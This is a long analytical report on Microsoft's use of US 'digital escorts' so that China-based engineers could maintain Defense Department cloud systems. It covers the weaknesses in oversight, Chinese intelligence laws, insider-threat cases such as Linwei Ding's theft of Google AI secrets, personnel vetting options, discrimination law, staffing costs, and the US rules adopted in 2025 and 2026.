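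DISA did not tell ProPublica what its managers did with the referral. About six months after the case closed, Microsoft filed the plan with the vague paragraphs on escorts, and DISA accepted it. When ProPublica asked about escorts in 2025, an agency spokesperson at first could not find anyone who had heard of them. The people who reviewed the plan either never received Schiller's information or received it and saw no problem.

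The government had another opportunity to discover the arrangement around the same time. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major hacks, examined a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board blamed security lapses at Microsoft. Its published report did not cover digital escorts, and two board members, Sherman and the former intelligence official Harry Coker, told ProPublica that they could not recall the board discussing them. There is no evidence that escorts played a role in the attack. Still, a panel of senior officials had studied Microsoft's cloud security and its exposure to China without learning that engineers in China helped run the Defense Department's cloud.

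After the story came out, Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, asked Hegseth in a letter whether an existing law should have brought some of this to light (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2025). She pointed to Section 1655, which she wrote, of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. It requires the department's contractors to disclose when a country that poses a cybersecurity threat has asked them to share source code. Congress passed it after news that HP Enterprise had let a Russian defense agency review software that the Pentagon used to protect its networks.

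The department did not propose a rule to implement the law until November 2024, six years later. Shaheen asked why it had taken so long. She also asked whether Microsoft's contract contained the disclosure clause, and whether the company had told the department that China's Cybersecurity Law required it to let the Chinese government review its code on request.

Section 1655 would probably not have exposed the escort arrangement. It deals with foreign governments inspecting code, so a company could answer truthfully without saying where its maintenance engineers lived. But a disclosure about Chinese law might have led a contracting officer to ask what else Microsoft did in China.

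### Who pays the assessor?

Kratos was best placed to notice how the practice differed from the plan, because it had seen demonstrations of escorting, but it was also working for Microsoft. A former Microsoft employee who went through several FedRAMP reviews with Kratos told ProPublica, "You're paying for the outcome you want." A former official at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, compared the system to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector.

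Kratos "vehemently denies" that its services are "pay for play". It says an independent nonprofit accredits and audits it for impartiality and competence, and that its staff are beyond reproach. Microsoft points out that FedRAMP requires providers to use a certified assessor, so it was following the process. The GSA holds that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. Company auditors in other industries are also paid by the companies they audit, and an assessor that approved everything could lose its accreditation.

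FedRAMP was not fully confident in this. It encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers privately about problems they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in official reports. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 Kratos and another assessor, Coalfire, privately said they could not get enough information from Microsoft to assess Government Community Cloud High (GCC High). GCC High is a version of Office 365 for more sensitive data than the ordinary GCC holds.

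Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet. It says its conversations with FedRAMP were normal collaboration and that Microsoft had supplied all the required diagrams. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Such a plan can end in loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some assessors more training.

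Payment may explain little about how the escort arrangement passed, though. Kratos told ProPublica that its job is to determine "if security controls are documented accurately". As far as anyone has shown, Microsoft's sentence about escorted access was accurate, in that unscreened staff asked for access and screened staff escorted them. An independent assessor who checked the sentence against a demonstration could also have passed it. To find the problem, the assessor would have had to ask where the engineers were and compare the answer with DISA's citizenship rule. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreign workers.

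### The approval of GCC High

FedRAMP's handling of GCC High gives some idea of whether the escort case was a one-off. ProPublica reconstructed the episode in March 2026 from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor examined it. The service then went to FedRAMP for a final review. FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moves through each part of the service and where it is encrypted. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email system, Exchange Online. Months later, they received a paper on encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption took place.

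This went on for more than three years. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the program, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had never set a standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. By October 2023 the reviewers had spent 480 hours on the service and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. FedRAMP's interim director ended the review and told the company it would have to start over.

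Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department sided with it. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which examined only two of the many services in GCC High. The team found problems with how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized the service on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks.

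FedRAMP approved GCC High mainly because agencies were already using it. FedRAMP had let them adopt it during the review, and by the end a refusal would have disrupted their work. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, never received the review team's negative findings, and has since met the conditions of the approval.

Unlike the reviewers of the escort plan, the reviewers of GCC High saw what was missing and asked for it for years. Yet they also relied on Microsoft's description of its own system in the end, because by then the government could not easily do without the service. This suggests that a better question from DISA might not have been enough. The Defense Department also depended on Microsoft's cloud, and refusing to renew an authorization over staffing would have been disruptive.

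It is less clear how far the weakness extends beyond Microsoft. FedRAMP staff told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the kind of diagrams Microsoft did not, and people familiar with Microsoft's cloud blamed its decades-old code. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found around 2020 that agencies' reviews of cloud services were sometimes poor. FedRAMP had authorized many of those services despite missing details.

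The program has since shrunk to about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House called for FedRAMP to conduct rigorous reviews and validate providers' security. The GSA now says its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have the information to decide for themselves. An omission from a security plan matters even more under that approach.

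The Justice Department had such a plan for GCC High. Its rules on who could work on its systems were also clearer than DISA's. Unless the department granted a waiver, only US citizens could "access or assist in" the operation or maintenance of those systems. An engineer who dictates commands to an escort is plainly assisting. Microsoft acknowledged to ProPublica that its written plan did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. A Justice employee said officials learned of the engineers in China from ProPublica's reporting. Both accounts could be true, because officials who were not part of the earlier conversations would have had only the plan to rely on.

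## How much risk do foreign nationals and foreign-based staff add?

Nobody has publicly traced an attack on a US government system to an engineer working through a digital escort. After ProPublica's first reports, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered two inquiries into whether one had happened. The US Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems* describes an outside audit of the code submitted by Chinese nationals and a separate investigation by the department's own experts. ProPublica reported that Hegseth wanted to know whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about". By July 2026 the Pentagon had told ProPublica only that it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

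Most of the engineers in China were presumably foreign nationals (not US citizens), and all of them were foreign-based (working outside the US). These two facts create different risks, though officials often treated them as the same thing.

### Why the lack of a known attack settles little

If an engineer in China had sent a malicious command, the system's log would have attributed it to the escort, because it would have run under the escort's login. To trace it to the engineer, investigators would have had to match the log entry with the right ticket and with whatever recording Microsoft kept of the session.

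An engineer could also have helped a foreign government without sending a harmful command. Someone who repairs a firewall learns how it is set up and can describe it to others. If hackers used that information months later, the attack would look like any other break-in from outside. Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the National Security Agency, wondered whether escorted engineers "could be part of an explanation" for some of the problems the country has faced. He had no evidence that they were, and an outsider would find the idea very hard to test.

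Still, the lack of a known case is some evidence against such attacks. Suppose that engineers had carried out five attacks over the decade, and that each had an independent 50% chance of becoming public. The chance that all five stayed secret would be about 3%. If each had only a 10% chance of becoming public, that figure would be 59%. The public record is therefore decent evidence against frequent, clumsy sabotage but very weak evidence against careful spying.

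### What Chinese law can compel

The argument that engineers in China are a special risk rests mainly on what the Chinese government can make them do. Critics most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. Under Article 28, a person who obstructs their work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

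Other laws add to this:

- The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 obliges companies that run networks to give technical support to the police and state security agencies when they protect national security or investigate crimes.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 obliges organizations and individuals to cooperate when those agencies collect data for the same purposes.
- The Counter-Espionage Law, which China broadened in 2023, obliges people to answer truthfully when state security officers investigate suspected spying.
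- Rules from 2021 on software vulnerabilities give suppliers of network products two days to report a security flaw to the industry ministry.

The vulnerability rules could matter a good deal for maintenance work, because engineers who repair a system tend to find its flaws. It isn't clear whether the rules would cover a flaw that an engineer in Shanghai found in a cloud operated only for the US government.

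The laws place formal limits on these duties. The National Intelligence Law also requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights, and the Data Security Law requires them to follow an approval procedure. None of the statutes expressly orders a software engineer to break into a foreign government's computers. China's foreign ministry has said the government never asks companies or individuals to collect data abroad in violation of local law.

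The wording of the statutes probably matters less than whether an engineer could refuse a request. Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, told ProPublica that Chinese officials can collect data "as long as they're doing something that they've deemed legitimate". He thought any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from China's security forces. An engineer who wanted to challenge such a request would have to do so in China, and would be legally required to keep the request secret.

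The argument therefore depends heavily on where a person is. Police in Shanghai can question an engineer who lives there, detain them or stop them from leaving the country, whether the engineer is British or Chinese. A Chinese citizen in Seattle may have the same duty under Article 7 as one in Shanghai, but no Chinese officer can lawfully arrest them there, and they can report any request for help to their employer or the FBI.

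Living abroad does not remove the pressure completely. The engineer in Seattle may have parents in China, own an apartment there or need to renew a Chinese passport. An American citizen can have parents in China too, and a threat to them might work equally well, but a rule based on citizenship would exclude only the engineer.

Daum also described two methods that need no legal compulsion. The Chinese government could place an intelligence professional in one of the jobs, or press the people already in them for information. Both methods are easier in China, where the intelligence services can work openly with local employers, but both are also possible in the United States.

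Engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere also worked on the Defense Department's cloud. Their governments have intelligence services and surveillance laws too. The case against using those engineers is weaker, mainly because their governments have less reason to attack US military systems and more to lose if caught.

### The disagreement about origin

Coker based his warning on how an intelligence service looks for opportunities, saying that he and his former colleagues "would love to have had access like that". When he learned that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement for civilian agencies, he told ProPublica that spies could use information from those systems to "swim upstream" to more sensitive or even classified ones. If so, it is less reassuring than it sounds that escorts worked only on unclassified systems.

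David Mihelcic, DISA's former chief technology officer, went further, calling any visibility into the department's network a "huge risk" and describing the engineer as someone "probably in the Chinese intelligence service". That description is almost certainly wrong for the typical Microsoft engineer in China, and nobody has published evidence against any of them. It makes more sense as an assumption when designing a secure system, because the department could not tell which engineer, if any, had been told to spy.

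Matthew Erickson, who helped build the escort system at Microsoft, said he had no reason to suspect someone more "just based on their country of origin", and that he saw no extra threat from Microsoft employees in other countries. His first point is fair, because you can infer very little about a person's honesty from their birthplace. His second is harder to accept, because police in another country can detain an engineer who works there, which makes that engineer a greater risk than an equally honest one they can't detain.

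Microsoft took a position close to Erickson's, that anyone with access can pose a risk. Defenses can sensibly be built on that assumption, but it doesn't mean that everyone poses an equal risk. The company also told Fox News that all staff with privileged access must pass federally approved background checks, a claim it could make only because it did not count the escorted engineers as having such access.

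Pradeep Nair said that Microsoft's controls left "minimal" risk, not that an engineer's origin was irrelevant. If he were right, it would hardly matter who the engineer was, because somebody would catch a bad command. But when an escort can't read the script they are pasting, the system's safety depends largely on the engineer's good faith, so a foreign government's power over that engineer matters a great deal. The escorts' limited training makes Nair's confidence hard to share and Coker's concern about location more serious than it would be in a better-supervised system.

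None of these four people gave a numerical estimate of the risk, and no good one exists. Prosecutions are a poor guide to how often people of different nationalities betray their employers, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring. The judge in the best-known AI theft case said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

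### Linwei Ding at Google

That case concerned Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired in 2019. He worked in the United States on software for the data centers that train large AI models, including data centers that Google rents to other companies. Those customers therefore relied on him as one of their provider's staff. Google described him as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

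According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Ding copied text from confidential files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He took more than 500 files this way from May 2022 to May 2023. They described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that runs thousands of those chips together. The charges did not involve model weights.

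Google already had many of the controls a security consultant would recommend. It logged file transfers, limited sensitive files to people whose jobs required them, and compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. It also automatically restricted network access for staff who traveled to China, North Korea or Iran. Ding still avoided immediate detection, partly by converting the files to notes.

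Ding spent almost five months of that year in China, meeting investors for a startup that had offered to make him its chief technology officer. He later founded a second company there, and he did not tell Google about either company.

In December 2023, Google noticed a new upload by Ding. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. Google found them about three weeks later, after learning that he had introduced himself in Beijing as the head of his own company. Its security staff then saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge for him in footage of the office entrance. The colleague had done this on three days that month while Ding was in China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*.

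In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* emphasized that he had applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and promised to help China build computing power on an international level.

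Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but kept the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He wrote in the ruling that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

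A rule limiting the job to US citizens would have kept Ding out. DISA's rule for Impact Levels 4 and 5 admits permanent residents, so it would have kept him out only if he had no green card. A rule requiring staff to live in the United States would not have excluded him, though it could have stopped him from working during his months in China if Google had known he was there. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because his dealings with the startups began in 2022.

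As far as the court could establish, Ding's motive was money. That weakens the case that compulsion by the Chinese state is the main risk, at least from a Chinese national in California. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, took 19 months to discover it. This is another reason to treat the absence of known attacks by escorted engineers as weak evidence that none have occurred.

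### David Barksdale and the teenagers' accounts

David Barksdale was a site reliability engineer at Google's office in Kirkland, Washington. Engineers in that role keep services running and need deep access to them. In September 2010, the news site Gawker reported that he had used this access to look into the accounts of at least four teenagers he had met through a technology group. In one case, he went through a 15-year-old boy's call records to find the name of the boy's girlfriend, then taunted him with it.

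Google confirmed that it had fired Barksdale for breaking its privacy rules. It also said that a limited number of people would always need such access to operate its systems properly, and that it was spending much more time auditing its logs. No prosecution seems to have followed, so the evidence comes from press reports and the company's statement.

A rule about where staff are based would not have stopped Barksdale, who worked in an American office. Neither his nationality nor a foreign government played any part in the reported misconduct. A background check could have helped only if he already had a record of similar misconduct. The control that fits this case flags any engineer who opens a customer's account without a repair to justify it.

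### North Korean workers with American identities

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing IT workers in remote jobs under false names. In the usual scheme, a worker applies using an American's stolen identity. The employer ships a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. The connection then appears to the employer to come from an American home.

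Christina Chapman of Arizona kept dozens of these laptops in her house. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a federal judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. According to prosecutors, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. In another case that prosecutors announced that summer, an overseas worker accessed the files of a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, including some subject to arms-export controls.

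A citizenship rule won't stop this fraud if the employer checks only documents, because the documents belong to a real citizen. A location rule won't stop it either if the employer relies on the laptop's internet address. Requiring applicants to appear in person and give fingerprints would stop most of these workers.

It would not stop all of them, because some Americans lend their identities. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a US citizen in Maryland, pleaded guilty in 2025 to a fraud in which he took remote jobs and let people overseas do the work. One employer checked his US passport and assigned him to a Federal Aviation Administration contract. Vong then gave a man in Shenyang, China, remote access to the work laptop.

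In both Vong's fraud and the escort arrangement, an American had passed the checks and held the login while someone in China did the skilled work. The important differences were that Microsoft ran its arrangement openly within the company, told DISA that escorts existed and had them watch the session. Even so, a rule that required checks only on the person with the login would have allowed both.

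### Four tests for access

A provider can restrict privileged access by citizenship, location, security clearance or continuous vetting. A security clearance is a government's decision, after investigating a person's past, that they may handle secrets. Continuous vetting means automated checks of criminal, financial, travel and other records for as long as the person has access. The Defense Department now uses it for its cleared workforce instead of reinvestigating people every five or ten years.

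| Test | What the employer or government checks | What it does best | Who could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Passport or immigration status | Excludes people with a legal duty to a foreign state, unless they hold two passports | Barksdale, if a citizen; Vong; anyone using a stolen identity |
| Location | Where the person does the work | Keeps staff out of reach of a hostile government's police | Barksdale; Ding while in California; a remote worker who hides their real location |
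| Security clearance | Past conduct, debts, foreign contacts and identity | Finds problems that exist before the person starts | Someone who turns dishonest or gets into trouble later |
| Continuous vetting | New arrests, debts, travel and similar records | Shortens the time before a change comes to notice | Someone whose misconduct leaves no trace outside the employer's systems |

The argument from Chinese law best supports restricting engineers by location, because location determines who can detain them. This is also narrower than restricting them by nationality, since a rule against work from China would have removed the engineers in the escort arrangement but still let Chinese citizens in Seattle do the job. US officials have not been consistent about whether they meant location or nationality. Hegseth announced an end to the use of "Chinese nationals", while the law that Congress passed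 that December bars engineers in China and other adversarial countries, according to Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*.

Location is easy to fake, however, so an employer that relies on it needs to know where the person is as well as where the laptop is. Google's comparison of badge scans with logins was a reasonable way to check, but it only worked if nobody lent out their badge.

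A citizenship requirement is simpler to verify, and it excludes some people whom a foreign state could pressure through their passports or prosecution at home. But citizenship doesn't measure loyalty. Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor who was born in China and became an American citizen, sold defense information to a Chinese intelligence officer. *Former US Navy sailor sentenced in San Diego for Chinese espionage* (General, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison. Wei was a citizen with a security clearance, so he had passed two of the four tests.

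Chinese intelligence also recruits inside the United States. In October 2026, a court sentenced Liren Lai and Yuance Chen to 30 months each in a case that involved attempts to recruit American military personnel and a $10,000 cash drop in 2022, according to EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026). Chen was a permanent resident, so he would have met DISA's nationality rule for Levels 4 and 5. He did not work for a cloud provider, but a recruiter could approach a provider's staff in Virginia as easily as he could approach a sailor.

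A security clearance covers more than the other tests because investigators look at debts, foreign relatives and past conduct, and normally only US citizens can get one. But it takes time and money, and it makes the holder somewhat more attractive as a target. Around 2015, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government stole personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for clearances. That information could help a foreign intelligence service find applicants with money troubles or relatives abroad.

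Microsoft's arrangement put the clearance in the wrong place, with the escort instead of the engineer who chose the commands.

Continuous vetting addresses the main weakness of a clearance, which is that people change after they receive it. It might have picked up Ding's long trips to China, which would have been a reason to ask what he was doing there. It would probably have missed his startups, because they were Chinese companies and would not appear in American records, and it would have missed Barksdale. Background checks, even continuous ones, therefore cannot replace monitoring how people use their access.

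For a system that matters to a hostile government, the cases support restricting access by both location and clearance, with the clearance held by whoever decides what the machine will run. Also requiring citizenship adds some protection, but less than its prominence in the rules suggests.

### What discrimination law allows

A US employer can't freely choose among these tests. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with four or more workers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing. This protection covers citizens, US nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and, in most cases, recent permanent residents. It doesn't cover people on temporary work visas, so an employer may prefer a permanent resident to a visa holder.

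An exception applies when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination, so a company filling a job that needs a clearance can insist on citizenship. The exception covers only what is required. A provider that hired only citizens for Level 4 and 5 systems, where DISA also accepts permanent residents, would need another legal basis.

Companies have got into trouble by reading such rules too broadly. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found that the company's export-control checks placed extra demands on permanent residents. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that it had wrongly cited export rules as a reason not to hire refugees and people granted asylum. Export rules treat both groups as US persons. The department dropped the case in February 2025.

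Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits larger employers from rejecting a person because of national origin, meaning the country they or their ancestors came from. An employer that passed over a Chinese-born American citizen because of China's intelligence law would risk violating Title VII. The act has an exception for jobs subject to national security requirements under a statute or executive order, but a company's own security concerns do not qualify.

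An AI company that rents computers from a cloud provider might want a contract that keeps all foreign nationals away from the machines holding its model weights. These rules make that difficult because the exception for contracts covers only government contracts. A private customer's request would not by itself entitle the provider to turn away a refugee or a recent permanent resident. The parties would need an applicable legal requirement, such as an export rule.

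A rule based on location is much safer legally than one based on nationality. US discrimination law generally doesn't protect foreign citizens working abroad, and a company can decide not to do certain work in China without asking anyone's nationality. It can also require every employee, American or not, to do the work from an approved site in the United States.

### The cost of a post staffed around the clock

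Indy Crowley rejected hiring US citizens as too expensive, without giving figures. A rough estimate is possible.

Keeping one post staffed at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or 8,736 a year. At 40 hours a week each, that requires 4.2 full-time workers, before allowing for leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of US software developers at $133,080 in May 2024. Engineers with both a clearance and specialist cloud skills probably earn more, so the table also includes an assumed salary of $200,000. The escort rates come from the Insight Global advertisement.

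| Who fills the post | Pay | Annual wages for one post |
|---|---|---|
| Escort, lowest advertised rate | $18 an hour | $157,000 |
| Escort, highest advertised rate | $28 an hour | $245,000 |
| Software developer, US median | $133,080 a year | $559,000 |
| Cleared cloud specialist, assumed | $200,000 a year | $840,000 |

If each worker is away for six weeks a year on leave, holidays and training, the post needs about 4.7 people, and all the totals rise by 13%. The totals exclude benefits, office costs and the staffing company's margin.

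For a single post, an engineer on the median salary costs between two and four times as much as an escort, a substantial difference but one Microsoft could afford. Crowley's argument gets stronger as the number of specialties grows. An escort can sit in on any repair because the job does not require understanding it, but an engineer who knows the storage system may not be able to help when the login service fails. If the government's cloud needed 100 specialties on duty at all times, it would take 420 engineers, at about $56 million a year on median pay. Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts, if all worked full time, would have cost $1.9 million to $2.9 million a year in wages.

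But most of those 420 engineers would have had little to do. The anonymous escort described hundreds of interactions a month with staff in China. If there were 500, and each took two hours, they would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six people's work. Specialists could cover nights on call from home, and Microsoft already had many engineers in the United States who worked on the same software. Paying some of them to get a clearance and join an on-call rota would cost far less than hiring 420 people. The saving depends on how many services had no qualified US person on their teams, which Microsoft has not published.

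## What do US rules require since the reports?

The Defense Department must now keep people based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off its cloud systems, even with an escort. In September 2025 it chose to keep allowing engineers from other foreign countries, under stricter supervision. Congress has also ordered the department to write security requirements for contractors that store or host its AI models, but they won't be binding until the department adopts them.

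### From Microsoft's withdrawal to the letter of concern

Microsoft gave up the practice within days of ProPublica's first report. On July 18, 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked Hegseth which defense contractors used Chinese personnel to maintain the Defense Department's systems. Hegseth said he would look into it and wrote on X that foreign engineers from any country "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems". Hours later, according to ProPublica, Microsoft's communications chief, Frank Shaw, announced that "no China-based engineering teams are providing technical assistance" for the department's cloud.

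Shaw's promise was much narrower than Hegseth's demand. It did not cover Microsoft's engineers in India, the European Union or elsewhere.

In a broader order signed the same day, Hegseth told the chief information officer to make sure that all the department's information technology, including cloud services, was secure against supply chain attacks by adversaries such as China and Russia (Department of Defense, 2025). A supply chain attack reaches its target through a supplier, so the order could cover maintenance staff as well as tampered software and parts.

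After a two-week review, Hegseth announced an end to the use of Chinese nationals on the department's cloud and a formal letter of concern to Microsoft for a "breach of trust". He made the announcement in a video that MeriTalk, a government technology news site, dates to August 27. He also told all of the department's software vendors to find and end any Chinese involvement in its cloud systems.

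The letter was a mild penalty. ProPublica notes that it ranks below a "cure notice", after which the government can terminate a contract if the company doesn't fix the problem. The department did not publish the letter, so outsiders can't tell which facts the department held against Microsoft, or whether they included the omissions in the security plan.

### The audit and the investigation

Neither the outside audit nor the Pentagon's own investigation has produced a public result. Hegseth did not name the auditor. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked about the status of both inquiries in December 2025, and it declined to comment in July 2026. The department may be withholding findings because a description of a successful attack could help the next attacker.

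The US Department of Defense said the audit would be free for US taxpayers. That suggests Microsoft would pay for it, which would give the auditor the same conflict of interest that critics see in FedRAMP's assessors. The auditor would be more independent if the Pentagon chose it than if Microsoft did, but the department has not said who would choose.

The investigation was also limited in scope. Hegseth said it would focus on Microsoft's employees in China, so even a complete report would not establish whether escorts had adequately supervised engineers in other countries, some of whom could still be doing the work.

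### The September 2025 requirements

In September, the department changed its Security Requirements Guide, the document that cloud providers must follow to win its authorization. ProPublica reported three changes:

- Only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" may work on the department's cloud systems.
- Anyone who escorts a foreign engineer must be "technically qualified" in the particular code, system or technology involved.
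- Providers must keep detailed audit logs that identify the escort and the person escorted, including country of origin, and record the commands executed and the settings changed.

These requirements contradict Hegseth's statement in July. If the department had meant to ban all foreign engineers, it would have had no reason to set qualifications for their escorts. An engineer in India could still direct work on the department's systems, as long as a qualified American was watching.

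The department had arguably loosened its own rules, too. It openly provided for escorted foreign engineers, which gave providers a much better defense than Microsoft had under the January 2025 guide. How long this lasted is uncertain, because InfusionPoints reads the June 2026 version as accepting escorts in place of screening only for people without electronic access. If that is right, a provider that still uses escorts for foreign engineers needs another basis for permission.

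The qualification requirement addresses the main weakness of Microsoft's arrangement. NIST's standard already called for "technically qualified" escorts but did not specify in what. Under the September wording, an escort who supervises a firewall change has to know that firewall, and general computer skills or a security clearance would not be enough.

The rule also makes escorting more expensive for the provider, because an escort who understands the repairs would expect an engineer's salary. A provider that followed the rule strictly would be paying two engineers for one job, and might prefer to have the engineer in the United States do it alone.

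The requirement's effect depends on how strictly assessors apply it. The department could ask for test results or work experience in the specific system, or it could accept the provider's word that its escorts are trained, an assurance Microsoft gave all along.

The logging requirement makes it easier to trace a command to the engineer behind it. Suppose an engineer in India gives an escort a command that opens a firewall port, and hackers enter through that port a month later. The new log should give investigators the names of the engineer and the escort, the engineer's country of origin, the command and the setting that changed.

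A log of commands can still omit what a script did, because it may record only the name of the script the escort ran. The record of changed settings would help, but a script that copied data might not change any settings, so the provider would need to keep the script itself.

The September wording is also vague about who counts as "from" a country. A Chinese citizen in Seattle, an American in Shanghai and a Canadian born in Beijing could each be "from" China on some reading. ProPublica described the change as a ban on China-based personnel, but a log that records "country of origin" suggests that nationality or birthplace matters.

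### Does the December law turn on citizenship or location?

Congress put a ban into law that December, in Section 1692 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual act that sets defense policy. President Trump signed the act on December 18 as Public Law 119-60. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a guide for procurement lawyers, lists Section 1692, the cloud provision, among the act's restrictions on dealings with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

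Published summaries of the section differ on whether it bars people by citizenship or by location. *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), from GovWin IQ, a market research service for government contractors, describes a ban on citizens of "foreign countries of concern". *Fostering Innovation & Technology*, from the House Armed Services Committee, one of the two committees that negotiated the final text, describes a ban on "individuals in covered nations". Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) refers more explicitly to people "physically located in certain nations", and ProPublica likewise wrote of anyone "based in" those countries.

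The location reading is almost certainly right. GovWin IQ's description closely follows an earlier House version, which did use citizenship. In September, Representative Elise Stefanik, a Republican on the House committee, had proposed in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* that no citizen of a foreign country of concern could maintain, operate or access a Defense Department cloud system, even under a US citizen's supervision. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA* summarized the same language as Section 1616 of the House draft, under a title about people "Who are Not Citizens of the United States or Allied Countries". The title in the bill Congress passed referred only to "Certain Individuals". GovWin IQ seems to have carried its summary of the draft over to a provision that Congress had since rewritten.

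The choice matters most for people who live outside their own country. The table shows whom each version would bar. "Not barred" means only that this rule would not exclude the person; DISA's citizenship rule could still exclude them.

| Engineer | Section 1692 (location) | House version (citizenship) | Hegseth's July statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Barred | Barred | Barred |
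| Chinese citizen in Vancouver | Not barred | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen with a green card in Seattle | Not barred | Barred | Barred, if "foreign" means any noncitizen |
| US citizen in Shanghai | Barred | Not barred | Not barred |
| Indian citizen in Bangalore | Not barred | Not barred | Barred |

Section 1692 agrees with DISA on the Seattle engineer, because a green card satisfies DISA's rule for Levels 4 and 5.

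GovWin IQ advised companies to verify the citizenship of everyone who works on the department's cloud contracts. Checking is sensible because DISA's rule depends on legal status. But an employer that removed a recent permanent resident from this work for being a Chinese citizen could not claim that Section 1692 required it, and might violate the ban on citizenship discrimination.

Because Section 1692 uses a location test, it would no longer cover an engineer who moved from China to Canada. Microsoft offered this move to some of the cloud employees it laid off in Beijing and Shanghai in June 2026.

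### What "indirect access" covers

Section 1692 requires Hegseth to prohibit both direct and indirect access. Microsoft can therefore no longer defend the practice by saying, as it did in July 2025, that its global workers had "no direct access" to customers' systems. An engineer in Shanghai who tells an escort in Virginia what to type has indirect access, however competent the escort is. Congress wrote the provision in response to that practice.

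A harder case is an engineer in Virginia who gets stuck on a repair and sends an error log to a colleague in Shanghai, who reads it and suggests a fix. The colleague never sends a command, but has learned something about the system and influenced what happens to it. The House version would have expressly covered this, because it also barred people from receiving information about the department's cloud. GovWin IQ lists "receipt of information" in the final law too, but that may be another leftover from the draft. A cautious provider would not let the engineer share the log.

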